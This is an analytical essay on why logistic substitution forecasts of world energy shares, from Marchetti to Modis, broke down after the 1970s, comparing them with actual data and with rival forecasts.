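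### Efficiency as a competitor

They proposed treating energy efficiency as another competitor. A household that buys better windows needs less heating oil, so in a sense the windows compete with the oil. Efficiency had also surprised forecasters. Many well-known forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s put American energy use in 2000 at least 40 to 50% too high.

To give efficiency a market share, Devezas and colleagues measured how much economic output the world obtained from each unit of energy, compared with 1960. If a fossil fuel supplies 45% of all energy and output per unit has risen by a factor of 1.5, the calculation is

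45% ÷ 1.5 = 30%, and 45% − 30% = 15%

Suppose an economy uses 100 units of energy today and would have needed 150 at the old efficiency. If efficiency is counted as an energy source, a fuel that supplies 45 units has 30% of the market instead of 45%, and the other 15 percentage points go to efficiency.

They applied the division only to fossil fuels, so that efficiency's share would shrink as theirs did. This treats the sources unequally. Hydropower with 6% of the market stays at 6%, although 6 units out of 150 are only 4%.

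The adjustment can make a constant fuel mix look like a substitution. Around 2000, oil and gas had 62% of the market, coal 25% and other sources 13%. The world's output per unit of energy had risen by about 45% since 1970. Dividing the fossil fuel shares by 1.45 leaves 43% for oil and gas and 17% for coal, and gives efficiency 27%. Fossil fuels then appear to be in steep decline, even if their actual shares have not changed.

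Part of the restored pattern was a forecast. For the years up to 2020, Devezas and colleagues used US Energy Information Administration projections of nearly constant fuel shares and an efficiency gain of about 2% a year. As they acknowledged, these assumptions make the adjusted fossil shares fall by about 2% a year. The assumed gain was high by historical standards. The Energy Institute reports that the world economy grew 14-fold over the past 75 years while energy demand grew sixfold, an average efficiency gain of 1.1% a year.

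Steady efficiency gains do not produce a logistic curve. If fossil fuels keep 87% of the market and efficiency improves by 1.2% a year, efficiency's share is 10% after ten years, 19% after twenty, 26% after thirty and 33% after forty. On the logistic scale, the slope of that share falls from 0.074 a year in the second decade to 0.033 in the fourth.

Efficiency's share also depends on the starting year. If the chart began in 2000 instead of 1960, efficiency would have no share in 2000, whereas oil's share is the same whatever year the chart begins. Output per unit of energy also rises when an economy shifts from steel to banking, even if no equipment becomes more efficient. Devezas and colleagues replied that factories moving between countries cancel out in a world total, which is true, but a worldwide shift toward services does not.

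The efficiency correction has a large effect on forecasts. In a separate statistical extrapolation, Devezas and colleagues found that renewables and nuclear power would reach 60% of the market in 2100 without the correction and in 2040 with it. Estimating how much oil the world will burn requires undoing the correction, and multiplying 30% by 1.5 gives the flat 45% again.

Devezas and colleagues concluded that the old pattern would continue if some new source, such as a mix of renewables and nuclear power, reached 30% of the market around 2050. They assumed that this source would grow at the traditional rate but did not specify the mix.

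### Coal with oil, and gas with hydropower

In 2019 Modis objected that, without efficiency, this repair worked only up to the mid-1970s. Measuring efficiency relies on estimates of world economic output, and he distrusts all monetary measures. He also considered efficiency redundant, because past gains had already slowed the growth of total energy use and so were part of his forecast of the total.

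He grouped coal with oil, and gas with hydropower, and kept nuclear power and modern renewables separate. His data began in 1965, when he thought the deviations had started and when BP's consistent annual series began. He argued that coal and oil belong together because they pollute the most and are both losing share, while gas and hydropower are cleaner and gaining share. He considered the similar drilling methods and pipelines of oil and gas to be technical details compared with a worldwide shift to cleaner energy.

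Devezas and colleagues wrote eleven years earlier and so did not discuss this grouping, but their reasons count against it. Coal comes from mines and goes mostly to power stations, while oil comes from wells and goes largely to vehicles.

Pollution is not a convincing reason for Modis's pairs either. Hydropower burns no fuel, so by this standard it belongs with wind and solar power rather than with gas. Coal gained about five percentage points between 2000 and 2008, enough to offset oil's losses, so the polluting pair did not decline in those years. Combining coal with oil also hides the biggest change on Marchetti's chart, oil's replacement of coal.

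Modis then divided each pair again, treating it as a small market, which he called a "microniche". Within the first pair, oil had 53% and coal 47%, and coal was gaining very slowly.

In the later chapter, Modis kept coal with oil but gave gas and hydropower a line each. The two versions compare as follows, with the totals of the first converted to exajoules and the actual figures calculated by the substitution method at 40% efficiency:

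| | 2025, first forecast | 2025, later forecast | 2025, actual | 2050, first forecast | 2050, later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 61% | 54% | 56.6% | 56% | 30% |
| Gas and hydropower | 33% | 33% | 29.4% | 38% | 38% |
| Nuclear | 4.2% | 4% | 3.9% | 1.0% | 4% |
| Modern renewables | 1.6% | 10% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 28% |
| Total, exajoules | 606 | 620 | 649 | 704 | 773 |

Within about three years, Modis had multiplied his forecast for renewables by six for 2025 and by five for 2050.

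### Why the forecast for renewables changed

The first paper starts from too low a share for renewables. It gives them 1.1% of the market in 2018, or 142 million tonnes of oil equivalent, while Carbon Brief's *BP data reveals record CO2 emissions in 2018* puts the share at 4%.

The most likely explanation is that Modis left out wind and solar power by mistake, although he lists both among the renewables. BP's figures imply that all modern renewables had about 3.6% of the market in 2017. Wind had 1.9% and solar 0.7%, according to Energy Bulletin. That leaves 1.0% for geothermal energy, biomass and the rest, which is almost exactly Modis's starting point.

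His growth rate of about 7% a year for renewables also fits. Rapier reports in *Renewables Catching Nuclear Power In Global Energy Race* that power from geothermal and biomass grew by 7.1% a year between 2007 and 2017, compared with 20.8% for wind and 50.2% for solar.

The mistake would also explain why Modis gives coal and oil together 63% of the market in 2018, when they had about 61%. Leaving out wind and solar power, which had about 3%, reduces the total to 97%, and 61 is 63% of 97.

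A different way of counting electricity cannot explain the low figure. If Modis had counted only the energy in the electricity itself, renewables' share would have been about 1.5%. Hydropower would then have been about 360 million tonnes of oil equivalent, but he gives 907 million.

Modis attributes the different results to BP's restatement of its data in exajoules, but a change of unit cannot alter a share. BP also began counting biofuels as renewables, which had a small effect. Energetica India's *Renewable energy added 41 percent to global growth in energy demand* (2020) gives renewables' new share for 2018 as 4.5%, about half a percentage point more than before.

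The new observations explain little of the change for 2025. According to Rapier, all modern renewables grew by 16.4% a year from 2007 to 2017. Total energy use grew by 1.5% a year, according to the edition of the Energy Institute's review that BP published in 2019. A straight line based on these rates has a slope of 0.14 a year and passes through 4.7% in 2019 and 10% in 2025. The actual share in 2019 was 5% according to S&P Global (2020), or about 4.5% without biofuels. Modis could therefore have forecast 10% for 2025 from the data he had in 2018 if he had included wind and solar power.

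The same line would give renewables 79% of the market in 2050. The figure in the later chapter is 28% because renewables receive the residual share there, which depends on how fast the other sources decline. In the first paper, renewables had their own line and nuclear power received the residual. Renewables could grow only at the expense of nuclear power, which fell to 1%.

Splitting gas from hydropower made no difference, since their combined share is the same in both forecasts. Almost all of the difference between the forecasts comes from the line for coal and oil. Its slope went from −0.009 a year in the first paper to −0.040 in the later chapter, where Modis fitted it to the years from 2012 to 2020. Leaving out wind and solar power probably made the first line too flat, because the data didn't show the share that coal and oil were losing to them. The second line was probably too steep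 because its data ended with the pandemic year. Since 2018 the actual slope has been about −0.026, between the two.

### How the later forecast did in 2025

The later forecast predicted market shares well. Renewables had 10.1% of the market in 2025, almost exactly as predicted. Nuclear power had 3.9%, compared with a forecast of 4%, and hydropower had 6.2%, compared with a forecast of 7%. Coal and oil were 2.6 percentage points above the forecast, and gas was 2.8 points below it. The actual share for renewables may be slightly too high, because the Energy Institute now counts the heat that goes into geothermal and biomass plants.

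Modis was even more accurate about wind and solar power. He expected wind to supply 24 exajoules and solar 26, and they supplied 24.4 and 25.3. He also expected solar to overtake wind after 2024, which it did in 2025. He based these forecasts on another microniche, made up of wind, solar and the smaller renewables. Up to 2023, solar and the smaller renewables followed straight lines fitted to the years from 2012 to 2020, and wind received the residual share. After that, wind's share declined along a straight line and solar received the residual.

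The forecast for renewables as a whole was accurate partly by luck. Their share was calculated as the remainder after the other sources, and the error for gas cancelled the error for coal and oil.

His forecast of total energy use was less successful. It came from a single logistic curve fitted to all the data since 1860. He gave a 90% range of 602 to 631 exajoules for 2025, and the actual total was about 649. The Energy Institute's published total of 600 exajoules uses the physical energy content method, so comparing it with his range would wrongly suggest that the forecast was too high.

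The first paper's range had failed even sooner. Energy use in 2018 was 3.6% above the forecast, but the range extended only 1.9% above it. Modis had put the midpoint of that curve in 1997, give or take three years, but in the later chapter he put it in 2005.

A forecast of no change after 2019 would have been off by five percentage points for renewables, where Modis was almost exactly right. For gas, which had 24.2% of the market in 2019, it would have been off by only one point, and Modis did worse because he expected growth. For coal and oil, Modis did slightly better than the no-change forecast.

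### Electric and non-electric energy

Terneus Escudero and colleagues suggested another regrouping in 1997. They got better results with two competitors, electricity and all other energy delivered to users, than with the primary energy sources.

The growing scatter found in national data is a reason for caution when merging sources. If one fuel is above its line and another is below, their sum can look smooth even though neither fits. Scatter around a fitted curve can also mean that the data are drifting away from it rather than becoming noisier.

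Their own grouping has only two competitors, so the original Fisher–Pry model applies and the forecaster does not need a residual share. It also accounts for the growing role of electricity, which helped coal to survive. But it does not predict whether coal, gas, nuclear power or sunlight will generate the electricity, which is what Marchetti wanted to forecast.

The substitution is also slow. Electricity makes up about a fifth of the world's energy supply, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Demand for it grew by 3% in 2025, while total energy supply grew by 1.7%. If both kept growing at these rates, electricity would reach half of the total only near the end of the century.

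### Choosing the groups after seeing the data

In 2019 Modis openly looked for combinations of energy sources that "will yield straight-line (logistic) behavior". Because he chose the groups for their good fit, the fit cannot be evidence that the groups are real.

A forecaster can group six sources (coal, oil, gas, nuclear power, hydropower and modern renewables) in 203 ways. If each grouping had a 5% chance of looking straight by accident, about ten of them would. This is only a rough guide because the groupings overlap. The forecaster can also choose the starting year, the source that receives the residual and the years used to fit each line. In the later chapter, for example, Modis fitted the line for coal and oil combined to the data since 2012, but used the last fourteen years for the split between them.

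In 2019 he wrote that the model worked only after he had paired oil with coal and gas with hydropower. In the later chapter he wrote that it worked only after he had combined coal with oil and grouped all modern renewables together. This time the model worked with gas and hydropower kept separate.

A good reason for grouping energy sources gives some protection against accidental fits only if it rules out other groupings. Devezas and colleagues grouped oil with gas because of how companies extract them, while Modis grouped oil with coal because of how much they pollute. Both reasons are plausible, so neither rules out the other grouping.

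Nearly flat lines are also easy to fit. In the first paper, the combined share of coal and oil falls from 63% in 2018 to 56% in 2050. Halfway through this period, a logistic curve and a steady fall in percentage points differ by only about 0.05 points. That is far less than the errors in energy statistics, so the data could not show that the decline was logistic.

The first paper also shows that data can fit straight lines despite a serious mistake. Modis found distinct straight lines for his groups even though the data apparently omitted the two fastest-growing energy sources.

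He makes forecasts that others can check, and he expects them to come true unless something unprecedented happens, such as a major war or the mastery of nuclear fusion. He does not count new technologies like artificial intelligence as exceptions, because their early effects are already in the data.

A fairer test is to fix the groups first and then compare the forecasts with new data. The later chapter has passed part of such a test, over five years. Its next forecasts are for 2030, when it forecasts that coal and oil will have 49% of the market and renewables 13%. If both groups instead keep their slopes since 2018, coal and oil will have about 53% and renewables about 17%. With gas, hydropower and nuclear power at their present shares, the total would be 104%, so at least one of these trends has to change before then.

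## When the lines broke, why, and what the cases have in common

Devezas and colleagues give a forecast and an outcome for each fossil fuel at the end of the twentieth century. The table below adds the error on the logistic scale, and the years a source needs to cover that distance at a slope of 0.046 a year, the typical pace in the world market:

| Source | Forecast | Actual | Error, points | Error, logistic units | Years at 0.046 |
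|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | 25% | −27 | −1.18 | 26 |
| Coal | 10% | 25% | +15 | +1.10 | 24 |
| Oil | 25% | 37% | +12 | +0.57 | 12 |

The conversion into years is rough because each line has its own slope. Measured by their own slopes, coal and gas were both about 24 years late and oil about 10. On the charts, coal and gas each had a 25% share in about 1975, which is roughly the share each actually had in 2000.

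Coal and oil fell further behind their lines over time, rather than staying a fixed number of years late. Coal's line, extended to 2025, gives it 3.5% of the market, but its actual share was 25.6%, a level the line passed 49 years earlier. Coal fell another 25 years behind in 25 years, which means that its share had practically stopped changing. Oil went from 12 years behind to about 30.

The three errors also add up to zero, since the forecasts gave fossil fuels a combined 87% of the market and their actual share was 87%. The match is partly luck, because the actual figures include hydropower and the charts did not. Without hydropower, fossil fuels had about 93%. Even then, most of the error by 2000 was in how coal, oil and gas split the market among themselves, and a good explanation has to account for that.

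### Three dates for one break

Modis puts the first deviations in the mid-1960s, Smil puts the change after 1973, and Devezas and colleagues put it in the mid-1980s. Modis credits Stewart as the first to notice that the curves were flattening. Stewart pointed this out in 1989, a year after Ausubel and colleagues published their forecast of a methane economy.

The two later dates are compatible because the old movement ended in 1973 and the new pattern was in place by the late 1980s. Devezas and colleagues plotted each year's energy mix as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for coal, for oil and gas, and for non-fossil energy. The points form a path that heads toward coal until about 1920 and then toward oil and gas until 1973. It then turns away from oil and gas, and changes direction again around 1987. They identify this last stretch with the flat shares.

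Marchetti and Nakicenovic's data ran to 1974. If the break began in the mid-1960s, as Modis dates it, the data they fitted their lines to already included about ten years of the break.

They could easily have missed it. If a growing fuel follows a line with a slope of 0.046 for forty years and then one of 0.026 for ten, a least-squares line through all fifty years has a slope of 0.044. In the final year the fuel is only 0.12 units below this line, little more than a millimetre on a chart ten centimetres tall. But if the fuel keeps its new slope, extending the fitted line another 26 years gives a forecast that is wrong by 0.58 units, half the actual error for gas.

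Whether this happened is less certain. Gas was still within about a percentage point of its line in 1970, and coal was losing share quickly until 1973. Modis was also looking back from 2020, and seeing the later points influences where a viewer thinks the gap begins. If the line on the chart was slightly too steep, the gap will seem to begin too early. Most likely, a small drift began in the 1960s and most of the flattening came after 1973.

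### Political and price shocks

Marchetti thought that the energy system absorbed every disturbance and returned to its trend. Smil rejected this in 2000, in a passage that Devezas and colleagues quote. He wrote that many forces had reshaped the system after 1973 and left it with "largely stable energy shares". The forces he listed include the worldwide return of coal, the troubles of nuclear power, the end of Japan's boom, the collapse of the Soviet Union and China's unexpected gains in efficiency.

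Two items on this list, coal's return and nuclear power's troubles, are part of what needs explaining. The Soviet collapse is a better candidate for a cause, because Russia and its neighbours now get more than half of their energy from gas, so a slump in their demand lowers gas's share of the world total. But gas had already been off its line for years when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

The best evidence for Smil's view is that coal's decline slowed abruptly after the first oil shock in 1973. Marchetti could reply that the lines had held through two world wars and a depression, but in Peterka's theory a shock changes the slopes if it alters the fuels' relative costs.

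A change in relative costs should produce new slopes, but the shares went nearly flat. In Peterka's equations, flat shares require all the fuels to cost about the same. Oil was expensive in 1980, cheap in 1986 and expensive again in 2008, so coal, oil and gas are unlikely to have stayed equally costly throughout. The shocks can explain why the old trends ended, but they don't explain well why no new ones replaced them for so long.

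Smil also objects to long-range forecasting in general. In *Energy at the Crossroads*, Smil (2006) told a science conference in Paris that energy forecasts are "not worth even the cost of the cheapest acid paper" they are printed on. But he agrees with Marchetti that a new source needs decades to win a large share, and adds that nothing like Moore's law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips, applies to energy systems.

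That belief led Smil to predict that, within two or three decades, no technique then under development could rival the established ways of converting energy, among which he counted nuclear fission. Nineteen years later, solar panels generated almost exactly as much electricity as the world's nuclear reactors. Smil had dropped Marchetti's straight lines but still assumed that change would continue at its past pace.

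### Addition or substitution

Another explanation, which the historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz gives in *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, is that new energy sources add to old ones rather than replacing them. Wood still provided twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024. He writes in his book, quoted in The Nation (2025), that people fell about 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year for burning, three times as much as a century ago.

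Many analysts now say that wind and solar power are so far only an addition to growing fossil fuel use. Jacobin's *Another Energy Transition Is Possible* (2026) points out that Fressoz goes much further and holds that no energy transition has ever taken place. He also thinks that energy sources help each other grow. In the early twentieth century, British coal mines used more timber to hold up their tunnels than the whole country had burned for heat a century earlier.

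Fressoz is talking about amounts and Marchetti's lines show shares, so both can be right. According to Smil, wood, straw and other plant matter fell below half of the world's energy in the late 1890s and provided about 10% in 2005, although people burned roughly twice as much of these fuels at the end of the twentieth century as at the start. On the logistic scale, their share declined by about 0.02 a year for more than a century.

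Accumulation also cannot explain why coal's share stopped falling. If the world had kept burning as much coal as in 1973 and met all new demand from other sources, coal's share would have dropped from 27% to about 17% by 2000. Its actual share was about 25%. The forecast was 15 points too low, about 7 because coal use didn't shrink and the other 8 because it grew almost as fast as the use of other sources.

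Fressoz's idea of mutual support could explain that growth, since it implies that fuels expand together. But his example of timber used in mines comes from a period when coal was rapidly taking share from wood. If energy sources supported each other as much in 1900 as in 1990, mutual support can't explain why shares changed in one period but not the other.

The best-known statistical test comes from the sociologist Richard York (2012), in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*. He used World Bank data on up to 132 countries from 1960 to 2009 and asked how much fossil energy use per person changes when non-fossil energy use per person rises by one unit. Full replacement would give a coefficient of −1, and pure addition would give 0. His regressions allow for lasting differences between countries and for events that affect all countries in a given year. They also control for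 demand, either with GDP per person alone or with urbanization, manufacturing and the age of the population as well:

| Effect of one more unit of non-fossil energy | GDP only | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| All non-fossil energy, on fossil energy use | −0.128 | −0.219 |
| All non-fossil electricity, on fossil electricity | −0.089 | −0.079 |
| Nuclear electricity, on fossil electricity | −0.221 | −0.163 |
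| Hydroelectricity, on fossil electricity | −0.099 | −0.086 |
| Other renewable electricity, on fossil electricity | +0.048 | +0.018 |

According to the second row, a country had to generate 11 to 13 kilowatt-hours of non-fossil electricity to avoid one from fossil fuels. The figures in the last row are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and York warned that wind, solar and similar sources were still too small to judge. The overall coefficients did not differ significantly across decades or between richer and poorer countries.

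These results depend on how well the controls capture demand. If a country's electricity use is growing fast for reasons that GDP does not reflect, it will build dams, reactors and coal plants at the same time, and the regression will show little replacement even if each dam made a coal plant unnecessary. By contrast, regressions that compare year-to-year changes and omit GDP show that wind and solar power displaced coal and oil in electricity generation almost one for one in 40 countries. But 27 of those countries were rich, and electricity use in most rich countries has stopped growing, which makes replacement easier.

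For Marchetti's lines the dispute matters less than one might expect, because shares are not very sensitive to it. Take a market with 94 units of fossil energy and 6 of other energy, and add 10 units of the other kind:

| Displacement | Fossil energy used | Fossil share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (−1) | 84 | 84.0% |
| York's largest estimate for all energy (−0.219) | 91.8 | 85.2% |
| None (0) | 94 | 85.5% |

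The amount of fossil energy differs by 10 units between the extremes, which is crucial for the climate, but the fossil share differs by only 1.5 points. The share lines could therefore have held even if York's findings are exactly right. He also did not study competition among fossil fuels, where most of the error in 2000 lies.

Defenders of substitution have good evidence from single countries. Age of Transformation's *The Delusion of "No Energy Transition"* replies to Fressoz that world totals hide real phase-outs in some nations and regions, and uses firewood as its main example. British electricity is a more recent example. According to Ember's *The UK's journey to a coal power phase out* (2024), coal fell from 39% of the country's power in 2012 to about 7% in 2017 and to zero in 2024, when the last plant closed. The amount of coal power fell too, by 140 terawatt-hours.

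The British case supports Marchetti's method less well. Coal's share of electricity fell in the 1990s and then stayed fairly stable until 2012. Between 2012 and 2017, coal's slope was about −0.43 a year, nine times as steep as the usual world line. Extending a straight line from the stable years would have suggested a long future for coal power in Britain, while extending one from the 1990s would have suggested a much more gradual end.

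### A pattern of the early industrial economies

Until the 1960s, rich countries used most of the world's energy, and they had industrialized in roughly the same order. So the straight lines may have described those countries rather than energy markets in general. According to *The Pace of Energy Transitions*, fossil fuels overtook firewood in the United States in the early 1880s, in Russia in the late 1920s and in China only in the 1960s. China was still replacing wood with coal when the older industrial countries were switching from coal to oil and gas.

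Such a delay can flatten a world line even if every country follows a perfect logistic curve. Suppose the world consists of two equally large groups of countries. In each, a new energy source takes 60 years to go from 1% to 50% of the market, which is what Häfele (1980), in *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments*, gives for the United States. The second group starts 80 years after the first:

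| Years before or after the source reaches 50% in the early group | Early group | Late group | World | World slope since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 17.8% | 0.0% | 8.9% | |
| +20 | 82.2% | 1.0% | 41.6% | 0.050 |
| +60 | 99.0% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 0.017 |
| +100 | 99.9% | 82.2% | 91.1% | 0.050 |

For the first forty years, the world slope is close to the one Marchetti and Nakicenovic measured, and much flatter than the slope of 0.077 within each group. The world slope then drops to about a third of that for forty years, because the early group has finished and the late group has barely begun. An observer who had only the first two rows would see a straight line and could not know that a pause was coming.

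This explanation fits the real world only in part. It requires the early group to have completed its substitutions, but gas still has less than 40% of the market in the rich countries where the charts showed it becoming dominant. The shift of energy use toward poorer countries also explains only about a third of coal's gap.

Sikirica (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, ran a related test on data from 146 countries from 1960 to 2021. She sorted them by their position in world trade into a core of dominant economies, a periphery that trades mainly with the core, and a semiperiphery in between. She found that alternatives replaced more fossil fuel in the semiperiphery than in the core, although the core should have replaced the most if substitution were a habit of the old industrial economies. This is possibly because countries in the semiperiphery built large dams.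 In some rich countries, new renewable plants may have replaced retired nuclear reactors instead of fossil fuels. Like York, she did not study competition among coal, oil and gas.

### A long pause

Devezas and colleagues called the flat period "probably a transitory phenomenon" because fossil fuels would eventually run out and alternatives were growing. They thought the competition for market share had never stopped.

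Recent figures partly support them. Fossil fuels' market share fell from 87% in 2000 to 79.8% in 2025 by the substitution method, a slope of −0.021 a year. The share is still falling, but at less than half the pace of the old lines.

The reason they gave has played little part so far. Coal and gas are losing share while the world burns near-record amounts of both, and solar power is growing because it became cheap. The old pattern has not returned either, since solar power is rising much faster than oil and gas once did, and the older fuels are declining much more slowly than their lines show.

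Their extrapolation without the efficiency correction puts renewables and nuclear power at 30% of the market in 2034. The share was about 20% in 2025, so reaching 30% on time would require a logistic slope of 0.058 a year, almost three times the average since 2000.

It also becomes harder to call this a pause the longer the shares of coal and gas stay nearly flat. They have done so for about half a century, almost half as long as the period over which Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their lines.

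### Plateaus and captive users

Marchetti's model cannot produce a plateau, but nuclear power reached one, and coal and gas have each supplied about a quarter of the world's energy for decades. Oil's share has been falling only slowly.

Hydropower had reached a plateau before any of them. Devezas and colleagues put its share at about 6% of world energy since at least 1980 and attribute this mainly to geography, because developed countries have already dammed most of the good sites. Marchetti's charts omitted hydropower, the one modern source whose share did not appear to rise or fall. Modis explains that Marchetti considered it insignificant, with less than 1% of the market, but the table in Häfele's article lists it at 6% in 1975, four times the share of nuclear power.

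The sources that plateaued all have some users who can't easily switch and others they can't easily reach. Power stations in countries with large mines depend on coal, vehicles depend on oil, regions with pipelines depend on gas, and hydropower needs rivers. According to Modis, Fisher and Pry warned of such locked market segments in 1971.

If the energy market is a set of such segments, shares can stay flat without the fuels happening to cost the same. A fuel may be so much cheaper than its rivals in one segment, and so much more expensive in another, that prices can change over a wide range without affecting where it is used. The early straight lines would then come from the period when oil and gas were still filling the segments that suited them. This explanation also fits the errors of 2000, because it applies to competition among fossil fuels as much as to competition with newer sources.

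A weakness of this idea is that an observer can always name a locked segment after a substitution has stalled. The idea can be tested when someone names the segment in advance. Marchetti and Nakicenovic came close to doing so with cars, but they trusted the straight-line forecast. The idea also implies that shares should start to move again when a technology opens a segment, as electric cars are beginning to do for road transport.

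### How the rival forecasts did

Forecasting energy use in 2000 was a popular exercise in the 1970s, and most forecasters did badly. The fairest comparison comes from Marchetti's own institute. While he and Nakicenovic were drawing lines, a much larger group at IIASA, with more than 140 scientists over the years, built detailed scenarios for seven world regions. Häfele published the results as a "high" and a "low" scenario. The table sets their shares for 2000 beside the straight-line forecast and a forecast of no change since 1975:

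| World, 2000 | Straight lines | High scenario | Low scenario | No change since 1975 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 10% | 29% | 29% | 28% | 25% |
| Oil | 25% | 35% | 35% | 44% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | 18% | 19% | 18% | 25% |
| Average error, points | 18 | 4 | 4 | 5 | |

The straight lines did more than four times worse than the scenarios, and more than three times worse than assuming no change. However, the scenarios had a later start, since the article presenting them appeared in 1980, after the second oil shock, while the data behind the lines stopped in 1974.

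The two groups worked at the same institute, but their projections for gas differed by a factor of almost three. Häfele opened his article with the American substitution chart and used its slow, regular slopes to justify a fifty-year horizon. His scenarios nevertheless kept gas at a nearly constant share, on the assumption that nobody would ship it between continents. The trade in liquefied gas shows that this assumption was wrong, but it exaggerated a real difficulty in transporting gas, which the straight-line projections left out.

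The scenarios predicted fuel shares in 2000 better than the extrapolation did, but the elaborate modelling does not deserve the credit. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar at IIASA, reproduced the scenarios almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of the study's key assumptions. He concluded that the projections were "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis". Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) tell this story in *What Can History Teach Us?* as a warning against complicated models.

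The scenarios were no better on nuclear power. Both gave it about 10% of world energy in 2000, when its actual share was about 6%, and 23% in 2030, which is not far from Marchetti and Nakicenovic's slower line. They gave solar energy little more than 1% in 2030, but solar power alone already had 3.9% in 2025.

A constant growth rate predicted total energy use in 2000 as well as the most accurate scenario did. Actual use was a little over 400 exajoules. The low scenario works out at 429 exajoules and the high one at 531, while Marchetti's growth rate of 2% a year, applied to the same 1975 starting point, gives 425.

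Forecasts of American energy use were less accurate. Craig and colleagues reviewed long-range forecasts for 2000, when the country used 103 exajoules. The last official forecast before the 1973 embargo, by Dupree and West, was 201 exajoules. A 1975 revision was still 172, and the economists Hudson and Jorgensen forecast 168 in 1979, even though the oil and electricity prices they assumed were about right. All three forecasts underestimated how much more efficiently Americans would learn to use energy. Marchetti would have made the same mistake. Extending his trend of 3% a year for the United States from the 1972 level implied by Dupree and West's forecast gives about 170 exajoules for 2000.

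The line for oil looked right for a while because errors cancelled, and the same happened with one of the reviewed forecasts. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future predicted American energy use in 1980 almost perfectly. It underestimated growth in the 1960s and did not account for the oil shocks, but these errors offset each other in 1980. Its forecast for 2000 was 37% too high.

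A logistic curve would have removed some of the error in another forecast. The engineer Chauncey Starr noticed that the fraction of American energy going into electricity generation had grown by 2.6% a year for decades. He extended this exponential trend to 2000 and got 50%, but the actual figure was 33%. His trend implies about 23% in 1970. A logistic curve with the same share and growth rate in that year reaches 45% in 2000, which would have cut the error from 17 percentage points to 12.

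People who championed a particular source made the largest errors. Smil's 2006 talk collects several of them. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, and Smil puts the actual figure at 81.5. Amory Lovins, a critic of nuclear power, expected renewable sources to supply about 32 exajoules that year, ten times what new renewables delivered. Bent Sørensen expected solar panels to supply 11% of American energy by 2005, when they supplied 0.08%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic were far more realistic than any of these forecasters about how little new sources would contribute by 2000.

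Lovins's forecast also shows that getting one quantity right is little evidence of getting another right. Craig and colleagues credit him with predicting total American energy use in 2000 almost exactly, when nearly everyone else's forecast was far too high. Like Marchetti in his forecasts for the world, he got the total right but the sources wrong.

Craig and colleagues doubt that anyone can validate a forecast of this kind beforehand. They apply four conditions set out by Hodges and Dewar. The situation must be observable, its structure must stay constant over time, the structure must also stay constant when conditions outside the model vary, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Satellite orbits meet all four conditions, but Craig and colleagues argue that long-range energy forecasts fail the two that require a constant structure. Marchetti believed a century of data had established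 that both were met, but the structure changed within a few years of the last data point.
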